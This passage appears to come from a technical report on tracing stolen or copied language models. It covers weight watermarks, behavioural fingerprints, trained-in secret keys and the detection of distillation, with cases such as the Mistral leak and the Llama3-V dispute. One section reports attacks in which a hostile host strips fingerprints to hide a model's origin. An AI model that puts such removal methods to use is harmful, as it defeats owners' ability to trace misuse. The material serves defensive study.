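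The method spreads each bit of the message over many weights. To store one bit, the owner selects R weights and a secret pattern of signs sᵢ, each +1 or −1. The owner adds γsᵢ to each weight to store a 1, or subtracts it to store a 0, where γ is a small number. To read the bit, the owner computes

C = Σ sᵢwᵢ.

A positive C means 1 and a negative C means 0.

Take the weights 0.031, −0.012, 0.007 and −0.028, with the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1. Before marking, C, the sum of each weight multiplied by its pattern value, is 0.008. If each weight changes by γ = 0.01, storing a 1 raises C to 0.048 and storing a 0 lowers it to −0.032. These changes are large relative to the weights, but a real watermark can use much smaller ones because it covers far more weights. The signal in C grows in proportion to the number of weights, R, while the random contribution of the original weights grows only with √R.

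Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. If each bit covers all R weights, the signal is Rγ = 6σ√R and the noise is σ√R, so the signal is six times the noise. In an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix with a σ of 0.02, γ would be 0.000015. Hundreds of bits can share the same weights because each bit's pattern is unrelated to the others. Together, 511 bits would shift a typical weight by about 0.0003.

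Later training can still flip some bits, so Brown and colleagues added an error-correcting code called BCH(511,447). It adds 64 check bits to a block of 447 message bits, which lets the decoder correct up to seven wrong bits. To reduce the damage from training, they also computed the direction in which a training step would push the layer's weights and made the watermark perpendicular to it. Marking a layer took 0.1 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip.

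They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens at several learning rates. Fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the message without errors. The margin may be smaller than this suggests, because 3 percent of a full 511-bit block is 15 errors, twice what the code can correct. The actual error rate was presumably lower, or the block was shorter. An owner could widen the margin by using more check bits.

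The test was also small compared with Code Llama's further training, which used 500 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues marked a single layer and assumed that others would behave similarly.

### Watermarks in quantised and pruned copies

Brown and colleagues report no results for quantised copies, but the formula for C gives a rough estimate of the effect. Simple 4-bit rounding adds an error of about 11 percent of σ to each weight. This error adds only a little noise unless it happens to follow the secret pattern. The table shows estimates for other changes, made the same way and assuming an initial signal-to-noise ratio of 6.

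| Change to the copy | Estimated signal-to-noise ratio | Expected wrong bits out of 511 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | Practically none |
| Simple 4-bit rounding | 5.96 | Practically none |
| Smaller half of the weights set to zero | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Further training on the scale of Code Llama | 3.2 | 0.4 |

By this idealised estimate, a watermark should survive changes that leave almost no 16-weight block intact. But an error rate of 3 percent corresponds to a ratio of only 1.9, so if Brown and colleagues' error rate was close to their stated limit, the real watermark was much weaker than the formula predicts. An owner would have to test the watermark on quantised copies before relying on it.

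The owner can also make the watermark easier to detect by aligning the suspect weights with the unmarked original, as for a cosine comparison, and then subtracting the original. This removes most of the noise, leaving only the watermark and any later changes. If fine-tuning has moved the weights by 15 percent, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from about 6 to 40.

Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal, so nobody knows how well this watermark would resist a thief who attempts it. The secret pattern should at least make accidental matches very unlikely. If an owner has marked 1,000 copies, the chance that an unrelated model yields one of their 128-bit messages is less than 1 in 10³⁵.

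Marking every copy differently complicates exact matching, because the owner needs a separate set of hashes for each server's version of the marked matrix. Hashes of the unmarked tensors still work for all copies.

### The leaked Mistral model

At least one leaked model, miqu-1-70b, carried a watermark. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. Other users soon suspected it came from Mistral. Its page specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and one machine learning scientist wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The model also scored unusually well on public tests.

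Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it had helped to identify the customer. It may have helped, but the public clues were the prompt format and the name.

In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion that Mensch started on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether quantisation had removed the watermark. Another replied that the leaked file was a quantised version Mistral had given to some partners. If so, Mistral could have recognised the file with an ordinary hash, provided it had kept a list of the files it sent out. A DLP scanner on Mistral's own network could not have stopped the leak, because the customer already had the model.

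Mensch also said that Mistral had trained the model starting from Llama 2, Meta's public model, so similarity to Llama 2 would have proved little. To identify the leaked file by its weights, Mistral would have had to show that the file was much closer to Mistral's original than to Llama 2 or other models derived from Llama 2.

### Traits from ordinary training

When the owner can only query a suspect model, the simplest approach is to look for traits acquired in ordinary training. The most useful traits come from data only the owner has, as a June 2024 dispute over two image-reading models showed.

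*llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a post by the Hugging Face user pzc163, accused the makers of Llama3-V of copying a model from the open-source group OpenBMB. The two projects had the same architecture and nearly the same code, with different variable names. OpenBMB found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with OpenBMB's code once the parameters had been renamed. This showed that the architectures matched, but not that the weights did.

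OpenBMB then tested an ability it had never announced. It had trained its model to read Chinese characters written on bamboo more than 2,200 years ago, using recent scans that its team had labelled but not yet published. It showed about 1,000 images of these characters to several models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and OpenBMB's model gave identical answers for 87 percent of the images. No other pair gave any identical answers.

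The mistakes are even stronger evidence, because two good readers would agree on correct answers anyway. OpenBMB's model got 194 images wrong and Llama3-V got 236 wrong, with 182 in common. Independent errors would have overlapped on only about 46 images. Some images are harder than others, which could explain part of the overlap. But if there were exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 752 of them, so they must have given the same wrong answer on the other 118 or so images where their answers matched.

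OpenBMB also found that adding noise to its own weights produced a model with nearly the same results as Llama3-V. Comparing the weights directly would have been a more decisive test, and was possible because Llama3-V's file had been public. Two Stanford students on the Llama3-V project apologised, acknowledged that the architectures were very similar, and said they had taken the model down, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*.

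Few models have such a secret ability, so researchers also search for unusual inputs that set one model apart. One method, ProFLingo, finds a string of text that makes the model give a false answer to a simple question, such as that the sun rises in the north. Other models should still answer correctly. This doesn't change the weights, so the owner can do it even after the model has leaked.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt2Fingerprint* that anyone with access to a model can find such a trait and falsely claim to own the model. A trait found after the dispute begins is therefore weak evidence. The bamboo test is harder to fake because it depended on unpublished data that OpenBMB could produce.

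### Keys trained in by the owner

An owner can create a more reliable trait by fine-tuning the model before release. This trait is usually a set of keys, each a secret question with an unusual answer. EditMF, for example, teaches the model facts about novels that do not exist, and the owner later asks for the name of a protagonist.

Newer methods mark all of a model's answers on one subject. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, train the model to favour certain tokens when it discusses the chosen subject. A secret rule, which depends on the preceding text, divides the possible next tokens into a green group and a red group. If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked answer of n tokens should contain about n/2 of them. The owner counts the number of green tokens g and computes

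z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

An answer with 130 green tokens out of 200 gives a z-score of 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 answers. The owner can ask ordinary questions and combine the results, so a thief has no fixed question to recognise.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, propose PROSE, which marks the structure of sentences instead of the choice of words. They train a model to end its mathematical answers with sentences that follow certain patterns of meaning. To test a suspect, they ask 100 new mathematics questions and count the matching conclusions. Unmarked models match by chance at most 2.95 percent of the time, so they set the threshold at

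100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5,

rounded up to 22. This formula keeps the chance of wrongly identifying an unmarked model below 1 in 1,000, as long as the 2.95 percent figure holds for the suspect model too. Marked models usually matched on more than 90 questions.

Sun and colleagues compared PROSE with five other methods on two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 3 to 7 billion weights. They pruned each model in two ways, both of which set individual weights to zero, and fine-tuned only the smaller Qwen model, on four datasets. The table gives the number of tests in which each of the six methods still identified the model.

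| Method | What the owner trains in | 4-bit | 20% pruned | 50% pruned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 8 secret prompts with a fixed reply | 2 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 1,024 questions with unlikely answers | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Chain & Hash | 10 questions with answers chosen by a hash | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
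| CTCC | A link between turns of a conversation | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | Choice of words on one subject | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| PROSE | Structure of concluding sentences | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

All six methods also survived 8-bit quantisation in every test. Unlike a hash, a trained-in answer does not depend on any one weight keeping its exact value, so moderate rounding does little harm. Heavy pruning and further training did much more damage.

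The perfect scores for PROSE come from its inventors, and results for the other methods vary a lot between studies. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a collection of French conversations and found that their own watermark kept a 100 percent success rate, while Instructional Fingerprinting dropped to zero. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data and found the opposite, although both groups found that Scalable Fingerprinting failed. Sun and colleagues used adapters to train in all the marks under matched settings, which may have suited some methods better than others. Owners should therefore test a method on their own model, with their own training recipe.

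Keys can also identify who leaked a model if each customer's copy has a different key. Chen and colleagues built a generator that turns a written description of a key into a small adapter that adds the key to the model. A company could use it to make these copies without a new training run for each one. They tested 300 keys on each of 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Between 96 and 100 percent of the keys worked at full precision, and 94 to 100 percent still worked at 8 bits. Most also survived fine-tuning on two datasets.

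However, they counted a key as working if the model's reply became significantly more similar to the expected one, even if not identical. To accuse one customer out of hundreds, the company would also need to show that the reply resembled the one expected for that customer's key much more than the one expected for any other key.

### Keys and a hostile host

Quantisation and fine-tuning damage keys only by accident. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies a host who deliberately tries to hide a model's origin. The host has the weights and knows the owner's fingerprinting method, but not the secret keys. The model must stay useful to paying customers, and the host has no equally good model to use instead.

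Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of about 1 and 8 billion weights. They measured the share of the owner's test questions that no longer identified the model after the attack. This share was 100 percent for eight methods, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and ProFLingo. It was 94 percent for EditMF and 65 percent for a subject-specific watermark similar to the one by Gloaguen and colleagues. In most cases, the attacks reduced the model's performance on four standard benchmarks by less than 10 percent.

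These rates partly depend on how strictly the owner compares answers. With a looser comparison, the attack succeeded on about 95 percent of 128 Chain & Hash keys, leaving about six that still work. Sun and colleagues required only two matches out of ten to identify a model with this method. An unrelated model that picked all ten answers at random from the method's list of 256 words would reach two matches about once in 1,500 attempts. In practice, it would do so even less often, because it would seldom use a word from the list.

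The subject-specific watermark survived the attack better still. Before the attack, a typical answer had about a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of coming from an unmarked model. Afterwards the chance was about 1 in 20, so a single answer was too weak to be useful on its own. But 35 of the 100 answers still passed a test that an unmarked model should pass only 1 percent of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance of 35 passes from an unmarked model is far below 1 in a billion. Nasery and colleagues call the approach a promising direction and note that an owner can combine many answers in this way, but they warn that a host who notices the questions might work out the subject and block it.

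As a related defence, *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints* recommends that the owner train and test for approximately right answers, so that a small change in wording does not hide the match. As with similarity scores, a looser test accepts more unrelated models, so the owner has to measure how many.

Nasery and colleagues did not test PROSE, which appeared after their attacks. Sun and colleagues showed that it survives translating the answers into another language and back, but they assumed the attacker did not know the sentence patterns. They did not determine what happens if the patterns leak or if an attacker can observe many tests. Nasery and colleagues also tested their attacks only on chat models, not on models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

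### Models trained on another model's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills. Developers routinely use it on their own models.

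The student starts from its own weights, which may be random or taken from an earlier model, and training adjusts them until its answers resemble the teacher's. It can have a different number of layers and a different architecture. Even with the same architecture, many sets of weights can produce similar answers, so training does not push the student's weights towards the teacher's. Exact matching finds no shared blocks, and the cosine similarity is about the same as for any unrelated model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to comparisons of weights "by construction".

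American agencies consider this a serious form of copying. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies used networks of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

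A DLP scanner would not flag this traffic, because it consists of answers the service is meant to send. A limit designed to slow the theft of a 2 TB file would also hardly affect it, because a billion tokens at 17 bits each take up about 2 GB. The agencies instead recommend looking for suspicious accounts and usage, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

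A model trained on another model's answers can inherit some of the traits trained into that model. Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a model marked with PROSE. When only 50 of the answers were about mathematics, the student gave 57 matching conclusions out of 100, above the threshold of 22. When none of them were, the test found nothing. The other five methods did not identify any of the students.

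This could help an owner prove distillation, but it makes a match harder to interpret. If a suspect service passes the PROSE test, the company behind it may have stolen the weights or only trained on the original model's answers. A secret key that students do not inherit is better evidence of copied weights, so an owner could use both kinds of fingerprint. A model that shows the PROSE patterns and also knows the secret keys probably contains the original weights. One that shows only the patterns could be a student or a copy that has lost its keys.

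### Proving theft

A match shows that one model descends from another, or at least learned from it, but proving theft also requires showing that somebody took the weights without permission. OpenBMB had released its weights publicly, so the complaint against Llama3-V was about missing credit and false claims. In the Mistral case, the customer had received the model legitimately, and the offence was passing it on.

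The table lists what a reliable match can establish and which questions remain.

| Evidence | What a match establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical blocks or highly similar weights | The two models share weights | Which came first, and whether both came from a public model |
| Watermark with its own message in each copy | Which copy the weights came from | Who took it, and whether that person had permission |
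| Traits from ordinary training | The models share weights, training data or answers | Which of these is the explanation |
| Trained-in keys | The suspect contains the marked model or learned from it | Whether distillation could have passed on the key |

Before releasing a model, the owner can compute a hash of the weights, watermark patterns and secret keys, and have an independent party record the hash with a date. In a later dispute, the owner reveals the originals, and anyone can use the recorded hash to check that the owner did not invent them after seeing the suspect model.

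Chain & Hash applies a similar idea to the keys themselves. A hash of the secret questions determines the answer to each one, so an owner can't look up a rival model's outputs and then claim them as its keys.

A watermark comes closest to connecting a copy with a theft, since it can narrow the search to one server or customer. The owner can then check who had access to that copy and compare the time recorded in the watermark with the access logs. If the logs show that an employee read the whole file without approval a week before it appeared online, the case against that employee is strong. If the marked copy went to a customer with 200 authorised users, the watermark identifies the customer but not the person.
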